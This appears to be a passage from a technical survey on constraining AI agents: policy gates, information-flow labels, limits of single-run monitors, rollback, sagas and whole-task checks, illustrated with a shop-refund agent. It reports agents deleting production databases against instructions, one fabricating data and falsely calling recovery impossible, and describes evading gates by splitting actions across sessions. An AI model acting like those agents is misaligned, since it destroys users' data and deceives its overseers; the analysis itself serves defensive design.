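All of these are safety properties, since each breach happens at a particular email or payment. They differ in what the gate has to know. For the revocation rule, it needs one bit, much like Schneider's monitor. (This assumes that the user revokes access with a button. If she writes "I think I'll take it from here" in the chat, somebody has to decide whether she meant it.)

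For the cap, the gate needs addition. It keeps a counter for each recipient *k* and day *w*, and allows a payment of *v* only if

spent(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ *c*,

where *c* is the cap. The shop's limit covers all of a day's refunds together, so its gate needs one counter per day, with *c* = 1,000. Suppose the shop has refunded $940 today and the agent proposes another $80. The sum is $1,020, and the gate blocks the call. The counter stays at $940, so a later refund of $60 still passes. On a quieter day the counter stands at $300, the sum is $380, and the gate allows the call, including when the $80 goes to order 1042 for a kettle that works.

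The rule about personal data is harder to enforce. Checking whether a recipient is on the approved list is a simple lookup, but whether an email contains personal data depends on what the text means. A pattern-matching program can find a card number but would miss "the woman above the bakery who has just had twins", which identifies a person to anyone in the neighbourhood. In practice, a model has to classify the text. Ray's theorem then guarantees only that the gate acts on the model's classifications, so the protection can be no more accurate than the model.

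The lamp refund is a similar case to this policy. "Refund only the order the customer means" is a safety property, because a trace violates it at the moment the wrong refund goes through. As with the handle for a single order, the gate would first need a reliable source for which order the customer means. The obstacle is this missing information rather than the kind of rule, so a more sophisticated policy language won't remove it.

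Even the cap depends on the gate having the correct date and an up-to-date counter. The date must come from a trusted clock, because an agent that could fill in tomorrow's date would get another $1,000. The gate must also handle calls one at a time. Suppose the counter stands at $900 and two conversations each propose an $80 refund at once. If the gate reads the counter for both refunds before updating it, it calculates a total of $980 each time and approves both, and the shop pays out $1,060.

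A more basic check on a policy is whether its rules can ever block anything. A typo can produce a rule against refunds that are both above $200 and below $150, which will never block a call. No program can find all such dead rules if the policy language includes two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, and no method can tell for every program whether it will halt.

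Ray's method can check policies in advance if counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers, though it may be slow for a large set of rules. These restrictions allow daily caps, quotas and revocation, but not "refund no more today than we have sold today", which compares one counter with another. A gate could still enforce that rule, but Ray's method could not check it in advance.

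### Why no gate can ensure that every payment is confirmed

The shop wants every refund to be followed eventually by a confirmation email. This requirement is not a safety property, because after any refund the email may still come. Ray's theorem therefore rules out a gate that enforces it.

When the agent proposes a payment, the gate must allow or block it before the agent sends the email that the rule requires. If the gate blocks the payment, it is not transparent, because it disturbs a run in which the agent would have paid and then sent the email. If it allows the payment, it is not sound, because the agent may never send the email and the gate cannot get the money back.

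An edit automaton avoids the dilemma by keeping the payment in a buffer until the confirmation arrives, but this works only where the platform can hold back an effect until the run commits to it. It could also leave the shop's agent stuck, because the agent waits for the payment company's answer before it writes the email, and the company can't answer until the payment leaves the buffer.

The shop has two simpler options. It can require the email to come before the refund, which the platform can enforce because "no refund before an email that announces it" is a safety property, but the email may then announce a refund that fails. A better option is for the platform itself to send a standard confirmation after every successful refund, as ordinary shop software does, so that the duty no longer depends on the agent. This only works for duties that a fixed program can carry out, which excludes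 replying to an unusual complaint.

### Permitted steps, forbidden result

An agent that may read confidential documents and email people outside the company can copy those documents into an email. Neither step breaks a rule that applies to single calls. Schneider's one-bit monitor would stop this combination. Muruaga's system extends the idea to a list of pairs of action types that must not both occur in one session. Its gate keeps the session's history and blocks any action that would complete a pair.

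Muruaga proves that no series of permitted actions can then reach a forbidden outcome if every forbidden outcome requires at least one of the listed pairs, the gate processes requests one at a time, and the list does not change during the session.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet. In 544 data-theft cases from a public test suite, the full list of forbidden pairs stopped every theft, but 39.9% succeeded when a single pair was missing. An agent can also avoid the pair "read, send outside" by copying a secret into a shared file and then sending the file to a colleague. The list needs a forbidden sequence of three actions to catch that. An attacker who splits the theft over two sessions gets past the gate because each session starts with a new history, much as a new session resets the running total in AWS's product.

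Some combinations consist of the same action repeated. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a calendar task to a live agent running on Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model. The local checks permitted each disclosure from the calendar, but the user had consented to only a limited total. Without a guard, the agent exceeded that total in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task left 20 failures, a difference that could easily be chance. A guard that added up the disclosures left none, and it blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the total, even without a guard. The successful guard works like a refund cap, so the 22 failures are evidence against gates that don't keep track of earlier actions, not against gates in general.

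Rules about combinations of actions also block harmless actions. If a rule forbids an agent from sending messages outside the organization after it reads a confidential contract, the agent can't email a restaurant about lunch.

Information-flow control instead tracks data by giving each piece a label, such as "private to the people at this meeting". Anything computed from that data gets a label at least as strict. When the agent proposes to send data, the gate checks whether the data's label allows the recipient.

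Doshi and colleagues illustrate the need for labels with a calendar agent. A user enters an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the colleagues an email that discloses the appointment. Nobody attacked the agent, and it did need to send an email. A model that screens outgoing mail might catch the leak if it infers what the appointment's title implies. With labels, the gate doesn't need to interpret the title. The label marks the title as private from anyone not at the appointment, so the gate doesn't allow it in an email to the colleagues.

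This suggests a way to enforce Ray's rule about personal data without a judge. If the shop's database labels the address field as personal when it returns an order, the system can track that label instead of interpreting the email's text. But the agent's model reads everything in one context, and nobody can tell which parts of it influenced which words of the email, so a cautious system has to assume that all of it did. Once the agent has listed the calendar, every email it writes is treated as private, and the gate blocks even the harmless ones.

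Doshi and colleagues mention several softer options. The application can remove unrelated events from the context before the agent writes. The gate can let through emails that follow an approved template, or ask the user about doubtful cases. Each option reduces protection or convenience.

Labelling by hand is expensive and automatic labelling is unreliable, so Doshi and colleagues propose that tools declare labels for their own outputs through the Model Context Protocol. A company can probably trust the labels from tools it built, but has less reason to trust those from other people's tools. So far the researchers have checked their design only in a formal model. An analysis program searched all traces up to a fixed length and quickly found leaks when there were no rules, but found none with the rules. The agent could still reschedule an event and tell the participants under those rules.

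### Free or busy, but not why

Labels track data as it moves, but a secret can leak without any data moving. Pandey and colleagues describe an assistant that schedules a team meeting for its user. It is allowed to tell her teammates when she is free, but not why she is busy at other times.

Suppose a busy slot in her week is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers her colleagues slot 10. If the same slot were a confidential interview and everything else were identical, the assistant would offer slot 11. She is free in both slots 10 and 11, and neither message mentions an interview. But the offer depends on why she is busy, so a colleague who knew the assistant's habits could learn something about the reason from it.

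Seeing this requires comparing the two runs. The rule it breaks is a hyperproperty, a term that Pandey and colleagues take from Clarkson and Schneider. A hyperproperty is a condition on a set of traces, unlike an ordinary property, which each trace meets or fails by itself. Schneider had already pointed out in 2000 that information flow works this way, because whether one value reveals another depends on what would have happened in other runs.

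For any two runs *t* and *t*′ of the assistant, the rule is:

if low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)), then *α*(obs(*t*)) = *α*(obs(*t*′)).

Here low(*t*) is the request and hi(*t*) is the private calendar. *D* keeps only the part of the calendar that the assistant may use, namely whether each slot is free. obs(*t*) is what the assistant discloses, and *α* keeps the parts of that disclosure that matter, such as which slots the assistant offers. So if two runs have the same request and the same free slots, the assistant must make the same offer in both.

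Pandey and colleagues then prove that a monitor of single runs cannot detect violations of this rule without raising false alarms. The argument is short:

1. Breaking the rule takes two runs that match in everything the assistant may use and differ in what it discloses.
2. A single run therefore always complies, since the only run to compare it with is itself.
3. A monitor of single runs reaches its verdict from one run, however much of that run it records.
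4. A monitor that raises no false alarms never flags a compliant run.
5. Since every run complies when taken alone, such a monitor never flags anything, and so it detects no violations.

The conclusion holds for any monitor of this kind, from a few lines of code to the best model available. The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on step 2. Suppose the assistant writes in its notes, "She has the interview then, so I'd better offer something later." Most people would call that good evidence of a leak from a single run. Under the formal definition, flagging it is a false alarm, because there is no second run for it to differ from.

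So the theorem rules out an exact monitor of single runs, but not a useful, imperfect one. Pandey and colleagues allow for this and list three ways to detect such leaks: accept false alarms, audit the agent offline on varied versions of the same case, or compare runs while the agent is in service. None of the six guard systems they surveyed compares runs, though they judged the systems from published designs and did not test the software.

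An assistant that picks a free slot at random may offer different slots in two runs without revealing anything, so a difference between runs does not prove a leak. A fairer requirement is that the reasons should not affect the probability of each offer. No finite number of runs can show with certainty whether this holds, so the result of an audit is always statistical.

In a test with nine language models as judges, the models detected a leak far more often when they were shown two runs together. When they judged each step of the leaking runs separately, eight never objected, and the ninth objected about as rarely as it did to harmless runs. When they were shown both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and the other flagged it in 17.

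Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 to see whether a capable assistant actually leaks in this way. In 80 scheduling runs, they kept the free slots fixed, varied only the hidden reason, and found no leak. The model also passed two smaller tests of ten runs each. In one, it refused to follow a planted instruction to forward its output, and in the other, it shared nothing beyond what the user had agreed to.

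There were no leaks in 80 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.7% (at 95% confidence), or 26% for the tests of ten runs. A first analysis had reported a leak, but when the researchers read the raw outputs, they found that the model had offered the same slots in both conditions and their software had picked up a chance difference in wording. The absence of leaks therefore depends on how the model behaved in these tests, so a company that switches to another model would have to run the audit again.

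The platform can prevent such leaks by withholding the reasons from the assistant. If the calendar tool returns only "free" or "busy", the two versions of the week look the same to the assistant, so its offers cannot depend on the difference. This holds for any model and needs no monitor. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge this solution, which lies outside their theorem because it changes what the agent sees.

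Restricting what the assistant sees has drawbacks. If it needs the full calendar for other work, the platform has to run it a second time, with the restricted view, to write the message to the colleagues. The restriction also limits how much the assistant can help. If it could see the reasons, it might notice that Tuesday's meeting is a routine catch-up and suggest moving it. A user who wants that kind of help has to let the assistant read the reasons, and then the platform can no longer rule out that they affect the times it offers.

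## Isolation, rollback and actions that cannot be undone

If a gate allows the wrong action, the platform can still limit the damage by keeping the agent's changes provisional until the task is finished or by reversing them afterwards. Both methods work much better for data that the platform stores itself than for effects in outside systems.

### Transactions and sagas

For decades, databases have handled half-finished work with transactions, groups of operations that the database treats as one. When the shop pays a refund, its own database needs a new entry in the refund ledger and a new status on the order. Without a transaction, a crash between the two changes would leave the refund in the ledger but not on the order. Inside a transaction, the database makes both changes or neither, a property called atomicity. Isolation means that transactions running at the same time don't read each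 other's unfinished changes. Many databases achieve this by letting each transaction read from a snapshot, a record of the data as it stood at one moment. A rollback returns the data to an earlier recorded state.

The shop's database can't roll back a transfer at the payment company. The shop needs a compensating action instead, such as an $80 refund to offset a mistaken $80 charge, but both entries stay on the customer's statement.

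Garcia-Molina and Salem built a method on this idea in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. A saga divides a long process into steps that take effect one at a time, and pairs each step with a compensating action defined in advance. If the third step fails, the system compensates for the second and then the first. This avoids locking data for hours, but it gives up isolation, because other people can see the early steps and act on them. For example, a hotel may turn away a guest because of a reservation that a saga cancels ten minutes later.

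### What a rollback may leave out

Rolling back an agent can mean restoring stored data, undoing the agent's effects in outside systems, or restoring its memory, which is the conversation and notes the model uses to choose its next step. Rolling back only one of these leaves it inconsistent with the other two.

Suppose the shop restores last night's database after a fault. Its records no longer show the refunds from this morning, but the agent's conversation still mentions them. The payment company has already paid these refunds, so anyone who relies on the records may pay them again.

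In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a case where an agent's memory and the data disagreed in this way. A user asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked and moved the files one by one to a place that didn't exist, which destroyed them. It then found the old folder empty and reported success. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the location recorded in its conversation. Vanlightly concludes that recovery should not depend on the agent that caused the damage. This seems right, because the false belief that led to the damage also misdirects the repair.

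Restoring only the agent's memory causes the opposite problem. If the platform returns the agent to a checkpoint (a saved copy of its state) from just before a refund, the agent has no record of the payment and will probably make it again. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that guards against this by recording each outside call before making it. If the result is lost in a crash, the runtime marks the outcome as unknown. It may ask the other company for a receipt, if that company offers one, but it never simply repeats the call. Restoring a checkpoint in this runtime also doesn't bring back permissions that the owner revoked after the checkpoint was saved.

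People can just as easily fix only the outside effect. An employee may get the payment company to cancel a mistaken refund but forget to correct the shop's own record, which is still marked "refunded". When the customer asks for her money, the agent reads the record and tells her she already has it.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on governing it or recovering from errors in it.

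### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's agent, which builds and runs software from plain-language requests. He had declared a freeze on all changes and had also told the agent to show him every proposed change first. According to SFist (2025), the agent deleted his production database anyway, and Lemkin says it then fabricated reports and user data to cover this up.

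The agent also told him that the data was gone for good. In a post of 19 July, which appears in a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that it had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data "manually", which may only mean that he started the rollback himself. Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, also credits the platform's checkpoints in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*

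The freeze was only text in the agent's context, so the agent could ignore it. The checkpoints were part of the platform, and they remained usable after the agent deleted the data and gave a false account of the deletion. Whether an agent reports truthfully depends on its own logic. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up data that the platform could restore with one command.

According to Replit's documentation, as quoted in The Stack, a rollback reverts database changes and the agent's conversation together. This keeps the data and the agent's memory consistent, but presumably also removes the agent's record of the deletion, so its context would contain no warning against repeating it. Replit's chief executive announced better rollback, a planning-only mode, and automatic separation of development and production databases. The separation is probably the most valuable of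 these, because an agent that can't reach production data can't cause damage there that has to be rolled back.

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, had a harder recovery in April 2026. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) relays the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. PocketOS was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway, despite an instruction not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless asked. The volume held the production database and its backups.

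Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. One call to Railway's API could delete a volume and its backups without confirmation, and the access tokens were broad enough to let an agent in staging reach production. The company began to rebuild its records by hand. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

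Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the database or the backups. Within days it restored the data and broadened its 48-hour delay on deletions, Tom's Hardware reports in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

PocketOS had backups, but the agent's credentials let it delete them along with the original data. A snapshot is a platform safeguard only if the agent can't destroy it. Delayed deletion provides this protection with little overhead. The platform accepts the delete command but keeps the data for two days, so the deletion can be undone if someone notices in time.

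### A pipeline that fails halfway

It is safer still to keep an agent's writes away from production data until the work is complete. Bauplan, a data platform company, does this with ideas from Git, the system programmers use to track versions of their code. Each write to a table creates a commit, a permanent record of the new state. A branch is a separate line of commits that an agent can extend without affecting the main line. A merge publishes a branch's changes to the main line all at once.

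In Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, the running example is a data pipeline, a program that builds tables from other tables. It joins New York taxi trips with a list of city zones to make table A, then makes table B from table A. Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*, explain what the platform does when someone, or some agent, runs it:

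1. It opens a temporary branch.
2. It reads the source tables from production.
3. It runs the code for each table in isolation and writes the results to the branch.
4. If everything succeeds, it merges the branch into the main line. If anything fails, it leaves the main line untouched and keeps the branch open for inspection.

The first run succeeds and publishes the new tables A′ and B′. The second run writes A″, another version of table A, and crashes before it reaches table B. On a conventional platform each table has its own transaction, so A″ would already be in production beside the older B′. Both tables would be intact, but a sales report that combined them would mix data from two runs. With the temporary branch, everyone keeps reading A′ and B′ until a later run completes both tables.

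To test whether agents could repair such a failure, Tagliabue and Greco broke the pipeline with incompatible versions of two software libraries and asked agents running on different models to fix it. Some models succeeded much more often than others, but production data was unharmed even when a model such as GPT-5-mini failed. The researchers, who work for Bauplan, present this as a demonstration of feasibility, not as a benchmark, and give no success rates. The design is better evidence than the demonstration, because an agent without permission to merge cannot change the main line.

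The method works cleanly because the pipeline's code has no internet access, so it can't have effects outside the platform, such as paying someone or sending an email. "Success" in step 4 means only that the code ran to the end. If an agent fixes the crash but leaves out half of the taxi trips, the platform merges the result unless the data's owner has supplied a check that catches the error.

### Sorting effects by whether they can be undone

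An agent that books a trip can't work on a branch, because the airline and the hotel won't keep a private copy of their reservations for it. In this setting, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, have the platform treat each effect according to how far anyone can undo it:

| Class of effect | Example | When the agent makes the call | If the task succeeds | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
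| Bufferable | Writing a local file | The platform stores the change | It applies the change | It discards the change |
| Reversible | Placing a refundable hold on a flight | The call runs at once | The hold stands | The platform cancels the hold |
| Reversible at a cost | Booking a hotel that charges a cancellation fee | The call runs at once | The booking stands | The platform cancels it, but the fee remains |
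| Irreversible | Sending an email | The platform keeps the call back | It sends the email | It discards the email |

The paper's example agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation to the traveller. The reservations run immediately, so the agent receives real booking numbers to put in the email. When it calls the email tool, the platform stores the message and reports that it is queued. After the last call returns, the software that coordinates the agent seals the transaction so that nothing more can be added.

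The platform then checks whether earlier work on the same bookings is still unfinished. It numbers pieces of work in order, and for each resource *r* it keeps a value, frontier(*r*), that rises to *e* only when all work on *r* with a number below *e* has finished. A transaction *T* with number *e*(*T*) may take final effect only if

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or changed.

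If another agent has meanwhile changed a booking that this agent relied on, the platform abandons the transaction and starts again. Otherwise it sends the email. If the flight reservation fails, the platform cancels the other reservations in reverse order and deletes the unsent email. The traveller may still owe the hotel its fee, which the platform reports as unresolved.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested their prototype, Atomix, against simplified versions of other methods that they built themselves. On τ-bench, the earlier version of the simulated customer-service tasks mentioned above, they made tool calls fail at random with a probability of 30%. Atomix completed 57% of 30 tasks without leaving unwanted side effects. The same model, GPT-4.1, had completed 60% of ten tasks when no calls failed, so Atomix offset most of the effect of the failures. A plain saga completed 7%, but returning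 to a checkpoint and replaying the calls completed 53%, a statistical tie with Atomix.

In 500 trials, the agent tried to send an email that should not go out because the task had failed, timed out or otherwise become invalid. No emails went out with Atomix, 200 went out with the checkpoint method, and 400 went out with the saga. A saga acts first and compensates later, which does not help once an email has been sent. No emails went out with two other methods either, but those methods needed more code for each tool.

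In a separate test, four agents handled the same order, some trying to cancel it and others trying to change its address. Locking the order only during each call still allowed about five conflicting changes per run, because an agent released the lock between reading the order and changing it. Atomix allowed none in 100 runs.

These results depend on a developer classifying every tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email tool, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails.

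The shop's refund tool is hard to classify. Although a refund compensates for a charge, charging the card again is a poor way to compensate for a refund, because the shop would normally need the customer's agreement. Mohammadi and colleagues class money transfers as irreversible, but if the payment company holds refunds until evening, the refund is reversible until then. The developer has to find out how the payment company handles refunds.

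If the platform treats both the refund and the email as irreversible, it holds both back and then releases them one at a time. It can't make the pair atomic, because the payment company and the email service have no shared commit procedure. The payment should go first, so that the customer isn't told about a refund that then fails. Atomix keeps the order of the agent's calls, which suits the shop's agent because it calls `refund` before `send_email`. But the agent has to write the email before the payment company has responded, so it shouldn't write that the money has been paid.

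### Checking a whole task before releasing it

Atomix establishes that a task's steps have finished and don't conflict with other work, but this alone doesn't establish that their combined effect is acceptable. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back the effects of a whole task so that the platform can check them together.

In the paper's example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads application logs that contain a secret access key, runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable on its own. Cordon writes the note to a shadow copy of the files, so the agent can read it back but the real files don't change. It puts the Slack message in an outbox. It also records which results went into which later steps, much as information-flow control does with data labels. At the end, it can trace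 the message back through the summary to the logs with the key, and block the message even if the key no longer appears word for word.

Checking all the effects together can also reveal that a command makes too many changes. In another example, a cleanup command deletes files only in a folder where the agent is allowed to do so, so a sandbox would allow it. Cordon counts the pending deletions and, because there are more than its policy allows, discards them all before any real file is deleted.

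Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks, each of which contained a violation. An unprotected agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro committed all 45 violations. Defences modelled on existing approaches, such as tool-call checks, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 in time, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. However, the researchers wrote both the tasks and the system, and the tasks covered five kinds of risk that Cordon was designed to catch, so the perfect score is weak evidence that it would stop violations nobody anticipated. One of the researchers also works at a company, and Cordon ran inside an unnamed commercial agent product. On subsets of two ordinary benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it, which suggests that it didn't block much legitimate work there.

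The protection lengthened the average task from 25.6 seconds to 31.4, including the wait for approval, when every risky action was approved. When every risky action was rejected, the average was 23.6 seconds, partly because some tasks ended early.

Ordinary undo commands can miss many changes, even to local files. In a separate test of rollback, researchers scripted five agent failures and ran 15 trials. Cordon reversed the changes in about four milliseconds, and the work could resume correctly in all 15 trials. Git's standard restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences, mostly because Git ignores files it hasn't been told to track, and the work could not resume correctly in any trial. Adding Git's cleanup command removed the leftover files but did not restore changed file permissions, and the work could resume correctly in 12 trials.

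### Somebody has to notice the mistake

None of these designs would have stopped the lamp refund. `refund(1042, 80)` is a valid call, and so is the email that follows it. If the shop's records used Bauplan's branches, the update would succeed and the platform would merge it. Atomix would release the payment and the email because every call had returned and no other work conflicted. Cordon would release them too, since the refund was authorised and the message was to the customer about her own order. Mohammadi and colleagues explicitly leave semantic validation to others, and Chen and colleagues say that Cordon does not provide complete semantic correctness.

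The shop may well have a snapshot from before the refund, but nothing in the snapshot shows that anyone should use it. Lemkin and Crane learned of their losses quickly because an application stops working when its database is missing. A refund on the wrong order causes no such failure, so the shop might discover it three weeks later, when an accountant compares refunds with returned goods.

By then a rollback would do more harm than good, because returning the database to its state before the refund would also erase three weeks of correct orders. The shop should instead add a correcting entry that moves the $80 from order 1042 to order 1041. If the customer paid for both orders with the same card, the shop need do nothing more about the refund, because she has received the $80 she was owed. The email needs no correction, since it told her that the refund was for the lamp. If she used two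 cards, the shop has to ask her whether she minds that the refund went to the other card.

The shop can improve its chances of noticing a bad change in time to undo it. IT Brew describes a cleaning company whose agent updates job records and may overwrite a correct record. A consultant added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary store and alerts an employee, who can undo a change that looks wrong. This helps only if the second agent or the employee recognises the error. The platform can allow more time for undoing a change, as Railway did with deletions, but someone still has to judge whether the change was right.

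### A correct refusal that costs the user money

Sometimes a platform stops an agent for a good reason but leaves the user worse off. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) gives the example of a user looking for a flat, whose assistant agent is allowed to pay a holding deposit and send the documents that the application requires. The deposit takes the flat off the market, and the user forfeits it if the application isn't completed. After the assistant pays, the letting agency's own agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification, far more than the user has agreed to share. A security monitor detects the violation and ends the process. This protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit and, most likely, the flat.

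A person handling the application without an agent could lose the deposit in the same way, but Bhatia and Neuman argue that this person could also negotiate, complain to someone senior at the agency, or decide that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. The monitor made that last decision without asking the user.

Delaying the payment until the end, as Atomix does with irreversible effects, wouldn't work here, because the agency reserves the flat only once it has the money. The assistant could have asked for the list of documents before paying, but that requires good planning by the agent, which no rollback mechanism can provide.

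Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching compensation to the permission itself. An agent often receives its authority as a capability token, a digital permit that it can pass on to another agent. In most systems that use sagas, the compensating actions are part of the first agent's plan for the task. When that agent hands work to an agent at another company, it passes on the token without the plan, so the second agent has no instructions for what to do if the task fails. Under the proposal, whoever issues a token that permits actions with real-world effects must also specify in it how to offset those effects. For instance, a token that lets an agent reserve money would also include the authority to release it.

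Bhatia and Neuman argue for the proposal but do not implement or test it, and they acknowledge that it leaves problems unsolved. Many tokens are useful because a company can check them without contacting the issuer, but this also makes it hard to tell every agent holding one that the task has ended. It is also unclear which company is legally responsible for carrying out the compensation. They also suspect that easy recovery could make developers less careful.

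No token can recover a forfeited deposit. For such cases they want the platform to ask the user before it stops. It would briefly summarize what the agents have completed or undone, what is pending and what nobody can undo, and the user would choose which loss to accept. That is clearly better than a bare error message, but the user may be asleep. The platform then needs a default, and refusing to send the documents seems better, since a forfeited deposit is a limited loss and nobody can recall a bank history once it is sent.

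The shop can strand its customer in the same way. Suppose its agent emails her to confirm the $80 refund before paying it, and the gate then blocks the payment because of the daily limit. The block is correct, but the customer is left waiting for money that isn't coming. She might have been better off with no answer, because then she would have kept asking.

Automatic compensation can also undo steps that should stand. If the refund goes through and the email service then fails, a saga that treats the two as one process would try to take back the $80, even though the shop owes it to the customer. A failed confirmation email doesn't justify reversing a refund, so the developer has to decide which failures should undo earlier steps.

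For the blocked refund, the shop could follow Bhatia and Neuman and attach the remedy to the refund permission. When the gate blocks a refund that the agent has already announced, the platform would open a case for an employee and send the customer a standard message that her refund is delayed. The employee could pay the refund the next morning, after the daily total resets. The platform can do all this without the agent, so the remedy works even if the agent has stopped or has reported that the refund went through.

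## Semantic correctness and why permission does not imply it

Nearly every mechanism described so far would allow the lamp refund, even though it was clearly a mistake. Calling an action correct can mean that it follows a written specification, does what the user intended, or fits the facts. Most refunds meet all three standards or none, so a shop seldom has to ask which one it cares about, but an agent that pays hundreds of refunds a week will encounter some that meet one standard and fail another.

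### Three standards for one refund

Suppose the shop's written rule allows a full refund if the customer reports damage, with a photo, within 30 days of the delivery date on record. Three customers write in about the same model of lamp.

One customer's lamp arrives smashed. She sends a photo on the third day, and the agent refunds her $80. The refund follows the rule and the lamp is broken, but the agent got her intent wrong. The lamp was a birthday present, and she had asked for a new one by Saturday.

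Another customer sends a photo of a lamp that won't light and asks for a refund. The agent gives him one, which follows the rule and is what he wanted. But the lamp works and only had a loose bulb.

The last customer's lamp also arrived smashed, and she wants a refund. The carrier recorded the delivery 33 days ago but left the parcel with a neighbour, who brought it to her last week. A refund would suit her and fit the facts, but it would break the rule. Yet whoever wrote the rule presumably wanted to give customers 30 days with the product.

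The original call, `refund(1042, 80)`, is wrong by every standard. The customer meant the lamp, the kettle works, and nobody reported damage to it. The gate allowed the call because the written rule appears only in the agent's prompt.

Semantic correctness depends on intent and facts. The written rule is good evidence of what the task requires, because the shop wrote it with such tasks in mind, but the birthday lamp and the loose bulb show that following it is not enough. For the late parcel, the agent should still pass the claim to an employee. An agent that overrides a rule whenever it thinks the author meant something else will sometimes be wrong about what the author meant.

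The customer's intent is also not enough to establish whether the shop owes her anything. It shows which order she is writing about and which remedy she wants, but a customer who dropped the lamp himself may want a refund just as much.

### What a machine can be built to do

Software engineers identified this gap between rules and the world long before AI agents. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) distinguishes a requirement, which is a condition people want to hold in the world, from a specification, which describes how a machine must behave where it interacts with the world. A requirement can serve as a specification only if the machine takes part in every event the requirement mentions, controls every event the requirement constrains, and can decide each step from what has already happened.

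Their example is a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. A small computer receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. It receives no signal when a visitor actually enters, so the zoo's requirement is not yet something a programmer can build. Jackson and Zave turn it into a specification with the help of some facts about the turnstile:

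1. Pushes and entries alternate, so there are never more entries than pushes.
2. Nobody can push a locked barrier.
3. Hydraulic damping leaves at least 760 milliseconds between one push and the next.

The computer must therefore keep the barrier locked while pushes equal coins, and must lock it within 760 milliseconds of a push that uses up the last coin. Then entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins, as the zoo wanted. In general, for a specification *S*, a set of facts about the environment *E* and a requirement *R*, the designer has to show that

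*S*, *E* ⊢ *R*,

meaning that *R* follows from *S* and *E* together. If the damping wears out, a second visitor can push before the lock closes and get in without paying, although the computer has done everything its specification demands.

The shop requires refunds for items that arrived damaged and for no others. Software can't observe the damage itself, so the shop wrote a rule based on reports, photos and recorded dates. It assumed that an item that looks damaged in a photo is damaged, and that the carrier's dates are right. The first assumption fails for the loose bulb and the second for the late parcel, so a gate that enforced the written rule perfectly would decide both claims wrongly.

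The lamp refund went wrong at a step the shop had no specification for. The instruction for that step was, in effect, "refund the order the customer's message refers to". Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains that a specification gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about its environment. This instruction doesn't give enough information, because the programmer would also have to know how customers talk about things they have bought.

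That is roughly why the shop uses a language model. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts agents with older automation, such as a program that keeps a group of servers in a desired state. The older program follows a policy that a developer fixed before deployment, while an agent is given a goal and decides at run time how to reach it. The model thus tends to do the steps that nobody has managed to write a specification for, so a checker has nothing exact to compare them with.

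### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on platform rules for correctness can be put in a few lines:

1. A platform serves many applications, so its rules decide on facts common to all of them, such as who is calling, which tool, what amount and what happened earlier.
2. Whether an action is right depends on facts particular to the task, such as which item is broken.
3. Two tasks can agree in all the common facts and differ in the particular ones.
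4. So platform rules alone cannot settle whether an action is right.

Suppose instead that the customer's lamp is fine, but her $95 kettle has a badly scratched lid and the shop has agreed to give her $80 back if she keeps it. Now `refund(1042, 80)` is correct. Let *g*(*x*) be everything the gate receives about a proposed action *x*. For the right refund *x* and the wrong refund *y*, *g*(*x*) = *g*(*y*). Any rule that decides only from *g* must allow both or block both, so it gets one of them wrong.

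The same holds for the planted commands that Siu and colleagues discuss, because a command to delete a file reads the same whether the file's owner or an outsider wrote it.

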